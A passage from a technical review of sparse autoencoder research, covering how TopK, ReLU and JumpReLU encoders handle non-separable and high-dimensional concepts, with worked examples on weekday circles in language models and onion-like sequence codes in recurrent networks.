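| 64 | 180° | 0.50 |

At k = 4, the wedge is too narrow and misses half the cluster. At k = 64, every latent with a positive score is active, so the wedge becomes a half-plane and TopK has the same problem as ReLU. At values of k in between, this arrangement would isolate A almost perfectly and reconstruct the data well.

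But many other arrangements reconstruct the data just as well, so the TopK loss doesn't favor this one. One of them is the pair of perpendicular axes that TopK used in its densest codes. With these axes, two latents that are never negative can reach only the quarter of the plane that extends from the decoder's offset in their two directions. To reach all six clusters, the offset must lie outside the ring they form. In the usual TopK design, the encoder measures directions from that same offset, so moving it can destroy the separation by angle. From (−4, 0), for example, clusters A and D lie in exactly the same direction.

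The experiment therefore does not confirm the paper's favourable rating of TopK on non-separable concepts. A run with k = 1 and only six latents would have tested TopK's geometry more directly, though one latent per cluster could reproduce a point's position only along one line.

The inner clusters also differ from the outer ones in two ways. They are non-separable, and they are closer to the origin, which means that reconstructing them badly adds much less to the SAE's loss. An SAE that output the origin for every input would have a squared error of about 9 on an outer cluster and 1 on an inner one. This doesn't affect the limit on ReLU and JumpReLU, which holds however they are trained. It may affect TopK, and moving the inner clusters out to a distance of 2, where a line can separate them, would show how much.

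### Two latents that isolate a cluster together

The limit of 2/3 applies when only one latent is used. Two JumpReLU latents can identify A if a point counts as A only when both are active. For example, the first latent can have the score 0.87x + 0.5y and the second 0.87x − 0.5y, each with a threshold of 0.43. Their values at the cluster centres are as follows.

| Cluster | First latent | Second latent |
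|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| B | 2.6 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2.6 |
| C, D, E | 0 | 0 |

Each latent alone detects A with an F1 of about 2/3. Requiring both latents to be active raises the F1 above 0.99. The first latent alone would be enough if the detector used its value as well as whether it is active, since that value is near 0.87 on A and near 2.6 on B.

This pair can be extended to a whole SAE by rotating it around the circle to make four more latents, so that six latents point at the six gaps between neighbouring clusters. Each latent is active on two neighbouring clusters, and each cluster activates a different pair of latents. If each encoder vector has length 1 and its matching decoder vector has length 2/3, the SAE reconstructs all six centres exactly. Its L0 is about 2, and its normalised error is about 0.002, which comes from variation within the clusters. This is an excellent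 SAE by the usual measures, and its latents together identify every cluster almost without error, but no single latent has an F1 above about 2/3 on any cluster.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves general versions of both results for ReLU SAEs. A single latent can isolate a concept exactly when the convex hull of the concept does not meet the convex hull of everything else. For infinite sets of points, the second hull includes its boundary. A group of latents that signals the concept only when all of them are active can isolate it under a weaker condition: the concept's hull must not contain, or come arbitrarily close to, any point outside the concept. Cluster A fails the first condition but meets the second, apart from the thin tails of the Gaussian clouds.

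Some concepts fail the second condition too. If a concept forms a ring around another cluster, the ring's convex hull includes that cluster. Any half-plane that contains the whole ring also contains the cluster, so requiring several latents to be active together cannot isolate the ring, no matter how many there are. Another rule could still detect it, such as "at least one of these latents is active", where each latent covers part of the ring.

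The theorems show that suitable latents can exist, so Zhang and colleagues also trained SAEs to see whether they arise. The data formed eight separate clusters in a plane, one surrounded by others. To form a group for a cluster, they ranked latents by their individual F1 on that cluster and required the top few to all be active.

| SAE | L0 | Best single latent, F1 | Group, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
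| ReLU | 9 | 0.405 | 0.887 (seven latents) |
| TopK | 7 | 0.441 | 0.958 (three latents) |

These scores for the surrounded cluster support the view that trained SAEs often divide a non-separable concept among several latents, at least in small examples. Zhang and colleagues report the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would score lower. But they combined latents in order of their individual scores, and searching for the best combination might have found better groups.

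They also found that single latents can score poorly even when a concept is linearly separable. A straight line could separate another of their clusters from the rest, and one ReLU SAE had a latent with a perfect F1 on it. But in the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 9, the best single latent scored only 0.475 on the same cluster, while three latents together scored 0.996, because training had not put a single latent's boundary in the right place. Finding out whether a concept is separable requires testing the activations themselves, for instance by fitting a linear classifier to them.

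All these groups were chosen using labels. Zhang and colleagues knew which points belonged to the surrounded cluster and used that knowledge to choose the latents. A researcher looking for unknown concepts has no such labels to narrow the search, and 128 latents form 8,128 pairs, before counting larger groups.

### What changes with more dimensions

In a plane, three clusters are enough to surround another, but in a space of d dimensions it takes at least d + 1. Six clusters can each be separated from the other five by a flat boundary if they are compact enough and no four-dimensional flat subspace contains all their centres. A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so a handful of compact clusters will be non-separable only if they share a subspace with few dimensions, as the six in this test do by construction.

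*SAEs you can see*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how much extra dimensions can help. One of its datasets has four clusters at the corners of a square and a fifth inside. According to the post, an SAE trained directly on the two coordinates can at most pick out a linear direction. The post therefore replaces each point with 100 numbers, which measure how close the point is to each of 100 fixed reference points. A TopK SAE with k = 1 and five latents, trained on these numbers, usually assigned the points to the five clusters almost perfectly. The change of coordinates explains at least a large part of this result, and the post raises the question of whether it explains all of it. A neural network may similarly spread out concepts that no flat boundary could separate in fewer dimensions, and a standard SAE would then pick them out without difficulty.

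Real concepts may still be harder to separate than six compact clusters. A concept's examples can extend over a wide region, and the hull of thousands of other concepts covers far more of the space than the hull of five. The test by Hindupur and colleagues cannot show which effect is stronger in a trained network.

Each point also belongs to only one of the six clusters. Hindupur and colleagues expect their argument about receptive fields to hold when concepts overlap, although which latents are active together may then differ. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that overlap makes a concept harder to isolate. In a second dataset, they let some of the twelve clusters overlap and also counted activity in the empty space between clusters as an error. On a cluster that overlapped with only one other, the best single ReLU latent scored 0.71 and a group of four scored 0.93. On a cluster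 that overlapped with three others, the scores were 0.28 for one latent and 0.63 for five.

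## What happens when concepts differ in how many dimensions they need?

A TopK SAE activates the same number of latents on every input, whether the input's concept varies in 6 directions or in 126. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on five artificial clusters of very different dimension. TopK reconstructed a cluster well only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and reconstructed nearly all of them well. These results fit the paper's ratings of the three encoders, but simple calculations show that TopK can sometimes reconstruct a cluster well even when k is no larger than the cluster's dimension. They also show that SAEs that can vary the number of active latents don't always use more of them for the concepts that need more.

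### Five clusters in 128 dimensions

The clusters are Gaussian, as in the six-cluster test, but lie in a 128-dimensional space. Each one spreads equally in every direction of its subspace, so its intrinsic dimension equals its span dimension. The subspaces have 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, and each contains all the smaller ones.

All five clusters have the same total variance, which removes most of the difficulty seen in the six-cluster test, where the inner clusters contributed less to the loss because they were closer to the origin. Equal total variance also makes each coordinate of a high-dimensional cluster small. If the total variance is 1, each coordinate of a d-dimensional cluster has variance 1/d, so the standard deviation of each coordinate is 0.41 in the 6-dimensional cluster and 0.09 in the 126-dimensional one.

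Hindupur and colleagues drew 6.4 million points from each cluster and trained SAEs with 512 latents on 70 per cent of them. For TopK, they repeatedly doubled k from 4 to 256. For ReLU and JumpReLU, they varied the sparsity penalty. They measured L0 and normalised error on 1,000 points from each cluster, and counted an error below 20 per cent as good reconstruction.

TopK had the same L0 on every cluster, and its error rose with the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster passed the 20 per cent mark at k = 8, and each of the others passed it only when k exceeded its dimension. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted their L0 to the dimension, though to different extents, and stayed below 20 per cent on nearly all clusters across the settings tested. (The paper's own design, SpaDE, matched L0 to dimension almost exactly at one setting.)

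The training curves show that the SAEs first learned each cluster's centre and then began to reproduce the variation around it. An SAE with too few active latents may stop partway through this second phase, so a high error here does not mean the concept is absent from the code.

Hindupur and colleagues also found that in the denser ReLU and JumpReLU codes, latents that responded most strongly to different clusters were often active together. They treat this as mixing of concepts, which is doubtful for these data because the axes of the 6-dimensional subspace are also axes of the other four subspaces. An SAE can therefore sensibly use the same latents for several clusters.

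### How much k latents can explain

The simplest baseline uses the same k perpendicular directions for every point. Because the cluster varies equally along all d axes, these directions explain k/d of its variance. With k = 32 and d = 126, that is about 25 per cent, which leaves a normalised error of about 75 per cent. For the error to fall below 20 per cent, k must exceed 0.8d.

The experiment cannot distinguish a threshold of 0.8d from a threshold of d, because it tested only powers of two for k, and each cluster's dimension d is two less than a power of two. For the 126-dimensional cluster, the nearest values tested were 64 and 128. The baseline would cross the 20 per cent mark at k = 101, and the trained SAEs also cross it between 64 and 128. The same is true for the other four clusters, where the baseline and the trained SAEs cross the mark between the same two tested values.

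A TopK SAE can do better than the baseline because it can choose different latents for different points. Suppose each axis has two latents, one for positive coordinates and one for negative. TopK then keeps the k coordinates that are largest in magnitude. For the point (0.5, 2, −1, 0.1) with k = 2, the first two axes explain 81 per cent of the squared length, while the two largest coordinates, 2 and −1, explain 95 per cent. In a Gaussian cluster, the large coordinates fall on different axes for different points, so with k = 32 and d = 126, choosing them separately for each point raises the explained share from 25 to about 72 per cent.

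The table compares the two strategies at the largest k that Hindupur and colleagues tested below each cluster's dimension.

| Dimension | k | Error, same k axes for every point | Error, best k axes for each point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 33% | about 4% |
| 14 | 8 | 43% | about 6% |
| 30 | 16 | 47% | about 6% |
| 62 | 32 | 48% | about 7% |
| 126 | 64 | 49% | about 7% |

Since the subspaces are nested, 252 latents would provide both directions of every axis for all five clusters, and the SAEs had 512. The calculation leaves out the clusters' centres, which would use some of the budget. Even so, choosing axes for each point should bring the error below 20 per cent when k is only about a third of the dimension. The trained TopK SAEs did much worse, and the paper does not investigate why. They may have learned to keep one set of axes active for all points, much as the densest TopK codes did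 in the six-cluster test. The fixed budget limits TopK, but training probably also affected the reported threshold.

### What a flexible budget responds to

ReLU and JumpReLU activate more latents on a high-dimensional cluster because more of its coordinates can exceed a latent's threshold. But those coordinates are also smaller, so each one is less likely to exceed it. The next table gives the average number of active latents on clusters with a total variance of 1, for a JumpReLU SAE with two latents per axis and the same threshold θ for every latent.

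| Dimension | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 14 | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| 30 | 17.5 | 3.0 |
| 62 | 26.7 | 1.1 |
| 126 | 33.0 | 0.1 |

With the lower threshold, L0 grows with dimension, but more slowly than the dimension itself. With the higher threshold, the 126-dimensional cluster activates almost no latents. A strong sparsity penalty can therefore leave too few latents active for the concepts that need the most. The low errors in the experiment suggest that most of the settings Hindupur and colleagues tried avoided this problem. Letting L0 vary removes the fixed limit, but the number of active latents then depends on the size of a concept's coordinates as well as their number.

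### How many directions a small budget requires

If an SAE may use only k latents at a time, it can still lower its error by having more directions to choose from. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower limit on how many it needs. Suppose that a concept has span dimension d, that its activations have length t, and that k is less than d. To reconstruct every activation to within a distance ε, the decoder needs at least

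C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

directions. The constant C depends on d, k and the concept's extent, but not on ε.

The proof compares volumes. N directions form at most about Nᵏ groups of size k. Each group spans a k-dimensional subspace and can reconstruct only the activations within ε of it. On the sphere of radius t, these activations form a thin band. A point in the band must be close to zero in the remaining d − k dimensions, so the band's share of the sphere shrinks like (ε/t)^(d−k). Together the bands must cover the concept, so Nᵏ · (ε/t)^(d−k) must be at least some constant. Taking the k-th root gives the lower bound on N.

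A circle around the origin has d = 2. Let k = 1 and allow an error of 10 per cent of the radius (a normalised error of 1 per cent). One direction can then reconstruct every point within 5.7 degrees of it. If its coefficient can be negative, it also covers an equal arc on the opposite side. Each direction therefore covers 11.5 of the 180 degrees in a half-turn, so the circle needs 16 directions. SAE latents are never negative, so an SAE needs 32. With k = 2, two directions with signed coefficients reconstruct the whole circle perfectly, as do three directions spaced 120 degrees apart with non-negative coefficients.

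When k = 1, halving the permitted error doubles the number of directions needed for the circle. For other values of d and k, the exponent determines how quickly the bound grows.

| Span dimension d | Active latents k | Exponent | Growth of the bound when ε halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 1.4 times |
| 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 times |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 2 times |
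| 16 | 16 | – | none: 16 directions give zero error |

The same argument applies to TopK at small k in the five-cluster test. Suppose an SAE must reconstruct every point of a given length in the 126-dimensional subspace with a squared error of at most 20 per cent. With exact volumes in place of the proof's cruder estimates, this requires more than 150,000 directions at k = 8 and about 550 at k = 16. The SAEs had 512, so no training method could have reconstructed all these points that well at either value of k. At k = 64, however, a suitable set of latents exists.

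The theorem depends on a condition Dalili and Mahdavi call local richness. The concept's activations of length t must include every direction in the subspace within some fixed angle of a chosen line, so that they completely fill a patch of the sphere. A Gaussian cluster meets this condition, as does a circle, since the sphere in two dimensions is itself a circle, but a helix doesn't because it is a thin curve in three dimensions. At k = 1, the number of directions needed to cover a curve grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, whatever its span dimension. A concept with seven possible values, such as the day of the week, needs at most seven directions if each value always gives the same activation.

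Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several concepts, after adding an allowance for noise and interference to ε. Here k counts all the latents active on the input, and it must still be smaller than the concept's dimension. SAEs for language models commonly have dozens of active latents, but a circle needs only two, so allowing 32 active latents does not force an SAE to divide the circle among many latents. If an SAE does so anyway, the covering theorem does not explain why.

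### Why an L1 penalty rewards extra directions

Dalili and Mahdavi's second result gives one possible reason. They show that an L1 penalty favours additional directions even when the existing ones can reconstruct a concept perfectly. Their loss for a single activation is half the squared error plus λ times the L1 penalty.

On a circle of radius 1, the point at 45 degrees has coordinates of 0.71 along each of two perpendicular axes. If an autoencoder has one latent along each axis and a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best code shrinks both values to 0.61, and the loss is 0.131. A third latent pointing at 45 degrees can represent the point alone with a value of 0.9, which lowers the loss to 0.095. Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries relies on the same reduction in loss.

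The theorem generalises this example to a concept that fills a sphere evenly. If λ is below t/√d, adding any direction in the subspace that does not lie along one of the original axes lowers the average loss. Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a decoder with spare latents that duplicate the axes. Turning one duplicate by an arbitrarily small angle already lowers the loss, so the simple solution is not a local minimum and training can move away from it.

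These proofs assume the best possible code for each activation, which a real encoder may not produce. The paper states that they also don't cover TopK. When k is at least d, the original axes already give a TopK SAE zero error, so extra directions cannot lower its loss. They don't raise it either, because TopK has no penalty on them.

Two of the paper's experiments show how TopK behaves in practice. In one, Dalili and Mahdavi built 768-dimensional activations by adding together four of 256 concepts, each with its own subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents at k = 64, enough for four 16-dimensional concepts at once, and at k = 32, which is too few. They then counted how many latents accounted for 90 per cent of the activity within each concept's subspace.

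| Dimension of concept | Latents, k = 64 | Latents, k = 32 | Variance explained, k = 64 | Variance explained, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 15.0 | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 646.8 | 92.6% | 47.1% |

At k = 64, the SAE used about two latents per dimension, as expected if each axis had one latent for each direction. Halving k barely affected concepts of up to 12 dimensions, but the 16-dimensional ones lost more than half their variance, and what remained was spread over 647 latents. The increase in latents is consistent with the covering argument, but the extra latents did not improve accuracy.

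The other experiment trained SAEs with 256 latents on a circle, a sphere and a helix. TopK and BatchTopK kept four latents active, more than the span dimension of any of these shapes, but individual latents still specialised in small regions. Spare latents may explain the difference between the two experiments. In the first, 256 concepts shared 4,096 latents, or 16 each, which is just enough for both directions of eight axes. In the second, 256 latents were available for only a few dimensions. If so, a TopK SAE can divide a low-dimensional concept among many latents just because they are available, without the loss favouring it. Dalili and Mahdavi address these problems with SASA, an SAE that activates latents in blocks.

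### When the budget is wrong on average

The number of active latents (L0) can also be wrong for a dataset as a whole. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that this damages an SAE even if every concept is a single direction. Its main toy dataset has 50 perpendicular directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with 11 present in each input on average. Some tend to occur together, and others tend to exclude one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 directions. With an L0 of 5, every latent became a mixture of several directions. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

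A smaller version shows how the mixing arises. On average, two of its five directions are present, and one direction tends to occur with each of the other four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution and set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four directions each acquired a component of the direction that tends to occur with them. The component was negative when the correlations were negative, and there was no mixing when there were no correlations.

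The SAE mixes directions because this improves reconstruction. Suppose one concept occurs alone on 40 per cent of inputs and together with a second concept on another 40 per cent, always at strength 1, and only one latent may be active. If the two latents point along the two concepts, the SAE misses one concept whenever both occur, and the average squared error is 0.4. Turning the first latent about 32 degrees towards the second concept reduces the error to 0.15. In the larger dataset, at an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the 50 true directions. Someone comparing reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simplified case that the correct solution is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low.

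Correcting the L0 budget later in training may not fix the latents. Many remained wrong when L0 was raised from 2 to 11 during training, although the SAE still learned the true directions when L0 was lowered from 20 to 11.

The right number of active latents is harder to define when a concept is high-dimensional. If the five clusters of Hindupur and colleagues are equally common, an input needs about 48 directions on average. A TopK SAE with k = 48 would match that average, but it would have too few active latents for the two highest-dimensional clusters and too many for the other three. BatchTopK can at least activate more latents on some inputs than on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK separately and expect it to behave like BatchTopK, but that assumption seems less safe when concepts differ in dimension.

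Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but the similarity between an SAE's latents may give an indirect sign of it. Latents that mix the same directions resemble one another, and in the toy data the average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. In BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, this similarity began to rise sharply as L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of over 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few latents to detect labelled concepts also did best near that value. Many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100, which this evidence suggests is too low.

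The measure is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at identifying the right one. On layer 5, the similarity stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values above 200. A correct L0 also does not guarantee success, since BatchTopK failed with one on the more crowded synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues.

On layer 12 of the same model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found signs that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. They measured how far activations extend along each decoder direction, because they expected mixed latents to overlap with many unrelated inputs. At an L0 of 750, most overlaps were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group of large overlaps appeared. They suspect that some latents had become purer while others had become more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, in which each latent has its own threshold, did much better than BatchTopK on the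 classification tasks at high L0. Concepts that differ in dimension could produce this pattern, but so could single directions that differ in how often or how strongly they occur, and the experiment did not separate these causes.

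## Do trained networks contain such concepts, and do standard autoencoders miss them?

Trained networks contain concepts that need different numbers of dimensions. There is much less evidence for concepts that no flat boundary can separate, and the clearest case comes from small recurrent networks. When Hindupur and colleagues trained standard SAEs on a small language model and an image model, single latents often matched the labelled concepts poorly, but the concepts' geometry may not be the cause.

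### Days and months in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that cannot be broken down into single directions. By their definition, a concept with several dimensions is reducible if some choice of axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and dog breeds, if each has its own direction, might be parts that never occur together.

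Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find candidates for such concepts. Because a sparsity penalty can favour extra directions within a plane, they expected an SAE to learn many latents with similar decoder directions there. They grouped latents by this similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order. Days and months did too in Mistral 7B, a larger model. An automatic score for irreducibility ranked the three GPT-2 groups 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000.

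A network can contain a circle without using it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", about as many as guessing would get right. Mistral 7B answered 31 and Llama 3 8B answered 29, and both did much better on months. Engels and colleagues therefore tested these two models by intervening on the circle:

1. They fitted a linear map from the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, with one angle for each day.
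2. They moved that point to the angle of a different day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts.
3. They checked whether the model now preferred the answer that would be right for the new day.

In the early layers, changing the position on the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation at that token. The intervention also worked with the plane found through the SAE. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer scored 2.01 higher than the original on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. The SAE therefore still represented the weekdays, using a group of latents.

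Hindupur and colleagues cite these circles as evidence both that concepts differ in dimension and that some are not linearly separable. The circles support the first claim, since the days of the week need a plane while other concepts, such as whether a statement is true, may need only one direction. They are weak evidence for the second, because seven days spaced around a circle form the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any corner from the other six.

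A weak representation of Monday could lie inside the polygon formed by strong examples of the other days, where no flat cut could separate it from them. But Engels and colleagues found that the circle's radius grows along a third axis, so the whole shape resembles a cone. A flat cut through the cone's tip can separate one day from the others at every strength.

### A ring or seven points

Later work confirmed that the circles exist but narrowed the claims about what they do. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating the month's position around its circle. When the researchers copied part of the layer-18 activation from a question about months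 into an ordinary addition prompt, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month.

This is compatible with the earlier intervention, because moving the point on the circle changes which day or month enters the calculation, whatever method the model then uses. Feucht and colleagues also found that the model uses separate circles for the addition, on which numbers repeat with periods such as 5 and 10. Changing positions on these circles altered the model's answers about hours, weekdays and months, but only when the change in position was large. The calendar circles may therefore matter less to the calculation than they seemed to, but the model still uses concepts that need a plane.

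Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the space between neighbouring days means anything. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

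Prompts that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", did not fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed close to the line from the centre of the ring to one of the two days, and moved inwards along it as the prompt became less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They tested only this ring, and note that a concept with seven values may be especially likely to look discrete. Colour, for instance, could behave differently.

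If they are right, the weekdays have a span dimension of 2 but no continuous coordinate around the circle. Each day is roughly a ray from the centre of the ring, and distance along the ray reflects certainty. Seven latents, one for each day, could then describe the concept accurately, even though a researcher looking for a circle might conclude that the SAE had split it.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how well the days are separated in ordinary text. They took 16-token excerpts that each ended in the name of a day and projected the final activations onto the weekday plane. The centres of neighbouring days were 0.90 ring radii apart, and an activation was typically 0.65 radii from its own day's centre. If the scatter is round and Gaussian, nearly a third of a day's examples lie closer to the centre of a neighbouring day than to their own.

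Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted the activations for all seven days together. To show this, Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The typical distance then fell to 0.23, and by the same calculation fewer than 1 per cent of examples would lie closer to a wrong day than to the right one.

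An SAE latent receives the activation without this correction. If its encoder direction lies entirely in the weekday plane, it will often confuse neighbouring days. But the plane covers only two of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, and the encoder can use the others to cancel the effect of the context if they encode how far the days have moved. Days that overlap in the plane may therefore still be separable in the full space. Training a linear classifier on the whole activation would test this directly.

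### Concepts distinguished by size

Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) give a clearer case of non-separability in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single vector as memory. There were 30 possible symbols, so representing every symbol in every position separately would take 270 directions, but the smallest networks had only 48 or 64 dimensions.

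These small networks use one direction per symbol and record each symbol's position by scale, adding its vector to the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the symbol that has the largest vector in the memory, removes that vector, and can then read the next symbol. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

A simplified version shows why no flat boundary can isolate a symbol in a given position. Suppose the symbols are c and d, and the three positions have scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The amount of c in the memory then identifies the sequence.

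| Sequences | Amount of c | Is c in second place? |
|---|---|---|
| ddd, ddc | 0, 0.01 | No |
| dcd, dcc | 0.1, 0.11 | Yes |
| cdd, cdc | 1, 1.01 | No |
| ccd, ccc | 1.1, 1.11 | Yes |

The amount of d is always 1.11 minus the amount of c, so all eight memories lie on one line. Sequences with c in second place alternate along this line with sequences that have d in second place. No single cutoff can separate the two groups, just as no single temperature cutoff could separate mild weather from both cold and hot weather.

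Csordás and colleagues tested three schemes that the trained networks might use to store a sequence: each position has its own subspace, each pair of neighbouring symbols has its own subspace, or the positions differ in scale. For each one, they assumed the scheme was correct, changed stored symbols in the network's memory accordingly, and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence.

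| Dimensions of memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Both subspace methods fail in the smallest networks, which suggests that these networks use the onion scheme. The success of the onion method is weaker evidence, because it also works on large networks that do have a subspace for each position. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the method can imitate the way those networks store symbols. Other tests on the 64-dimensional networks are consistent with the onion explanation. Neither a linear classifier nor a small neural network could read the whole sequence from the memory in one step, but decoders that removed one symbol at a time could.

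The result shows that training can produce concepts that are not linearly separable. It is weaker evidence of how common they are in the models people usually study with SAEs. Networks with enough dimensions used ordinary subspaces, and the experiments did not include transformers, the architecture of current language models. Csordás and colleagues expect that transformers could learn similar codes, because a language model must also fit many concepts into relatively few dimensions.

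### A grammar with known parts of speech

Hindupur and colleagues looked for both properties in a small transformer trained on an artificial version of English. The grammar comes from Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. It is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols, with a probability for each rule:

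- A sentence becomes a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase becomes a pronoun, a noun, an adjective and a noun, or two noun phrases joined by a conjunction.
- A verb phrase becomes a verb, a verb and a noun phrase, a verb phrase and an adverb, or two verb phrases joined by a conjunction.

A program starts with the symbol for a sentence and keeps choosing grammar rules at random until only words remain. For example, it might expand the noun phrase into an adjective and a noun, and the verb phrase into a verb and a second noun phrase. The second noun phrase might then become a pronoun. With English words filled in, the result could be "small dogs chase them". The grammar has six parts of speech with ten words each.

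The program chooses the part of speech before the word, so every label is correct. Parts of speech also determine much of what can come next. For example, only a noun can follow an adjective. Menon and colleagues' transformers produced grammatical strings more than 99 per cent of the time, so their activations must carry information that serves the same function as these categories. However, Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the same language can be described in other ways.

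Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 128-dimensional activations on this grammar, and trained SAEs with 256 latents on the activations between the two layers. They approximated each part of speech's span dimension by counting the directions needed to account for 99 per cent of its variance. This count differed between parts of speech. The value of k at which TopK's normalised error fell below 5 per cent also differed, much as it did for the five toy clusters.

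This is direct evidence of differing dimension in a trained network, although the dimensions need not describe the part of speech itself. Without context, each of the ten nouns would be a single point, and ten points span at most nine dimensions around their average. Any further dimensions must come from a noun's position or the words before it. An SAE still has to reconstruct that variation, so TopK's difficulty is real wherever the variation comes from.

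The evidence on separability is less direct. Hindupur and colleagues report that SpaDE's best latents reached F1 scores of 1, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. The ReLU and JumpReLU scores also peaked at different levels of sparsity for different parts of speech, from which they infer that some parts of speech are harder to separate linearly than others.

### Other reasons for a low F1

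Whether a flat boundary can isolate the adjectives does not depend on how sparse the SAE's code is. A score that rises and falls with sparsity therefore suggests that linear separability is not the only factor. In a sparse code, each latent may cover only part of a concept, which lowers recall, while in a dense code it may spread to other concepts, which lowers precision. The score could then peak at different sparsity levels for parts of speech that differ in frequency or internal variety.

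There is also reason to expect these six concepts to be linearly separable. A transformer's first layer adds its output to the current word's vector, so that vector is still part of the activation. If the language's 60 word vectors are linearly independent, which is possible in 128 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate any group of them from the rest. Training may instead have made the vectors within each part of speech almost identical, but they would then form six compact clusters, which are probably separable in 128 dimensions. The layer's output could still blur the boundaries, and a linear classifier would show whether it does.

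The performance of Menon and colleagues' SAEs depended heavily on the training setup. They replaced the transformer's activations with SAE reconstructions and measured how often the transformer still produced valid strings. On the English-like grammar, TopK SAEs averaged 92 per cent without normalisation and less than 1 per cent when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty averaged about 1 per cent at best, and they consistently failed to find interpretable latents in them. When reconstruction is that poor, a missing latent is weak evidence about the shape of the concept.

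Some of their TopK SAEs did have single latents that matched parts of speech. With 1,024 latents and k = 128, the correlation between a latent's value and the label was 0.93 for conjunctions, 0.96 for verbs, 0.99 for adjectives and above 0.99 for adverbs. These codes were hardly sparse, since k was as large as the number of dimensions. The result shows that a single latent of a standard SAE can closely match a part of speech, but it doesn't prove that the parts of speech are linearly separable, because a TopK latent need not be active on a half-space.

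A latent can closely match a concept even if the network does not use the latent's direction. Menon and colleagues fixed the adjective latent at a series of values while the transformer generated text. If the latent controlled how the network processes adjectives, raising it should have made nouns more likely to follow, but the mix of parts of speech and the share of grammatical strings barely changed.

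They then added a term to the SAE's loss that rewards latents with predictable effects on the output. It blends the codes of two tokens and penalises the SAE if the network's output is not the corresponding blend. This produced latents that changed the output as expected for adjectives, verbs and adverbs, but not for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions. Menon and colleagues suggest this is probably because the words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb are always the same, while those that can follow a noun depend on its role. A verb can follow a noun only if the noun is a subject, and an adverb can follow only if it is an object.

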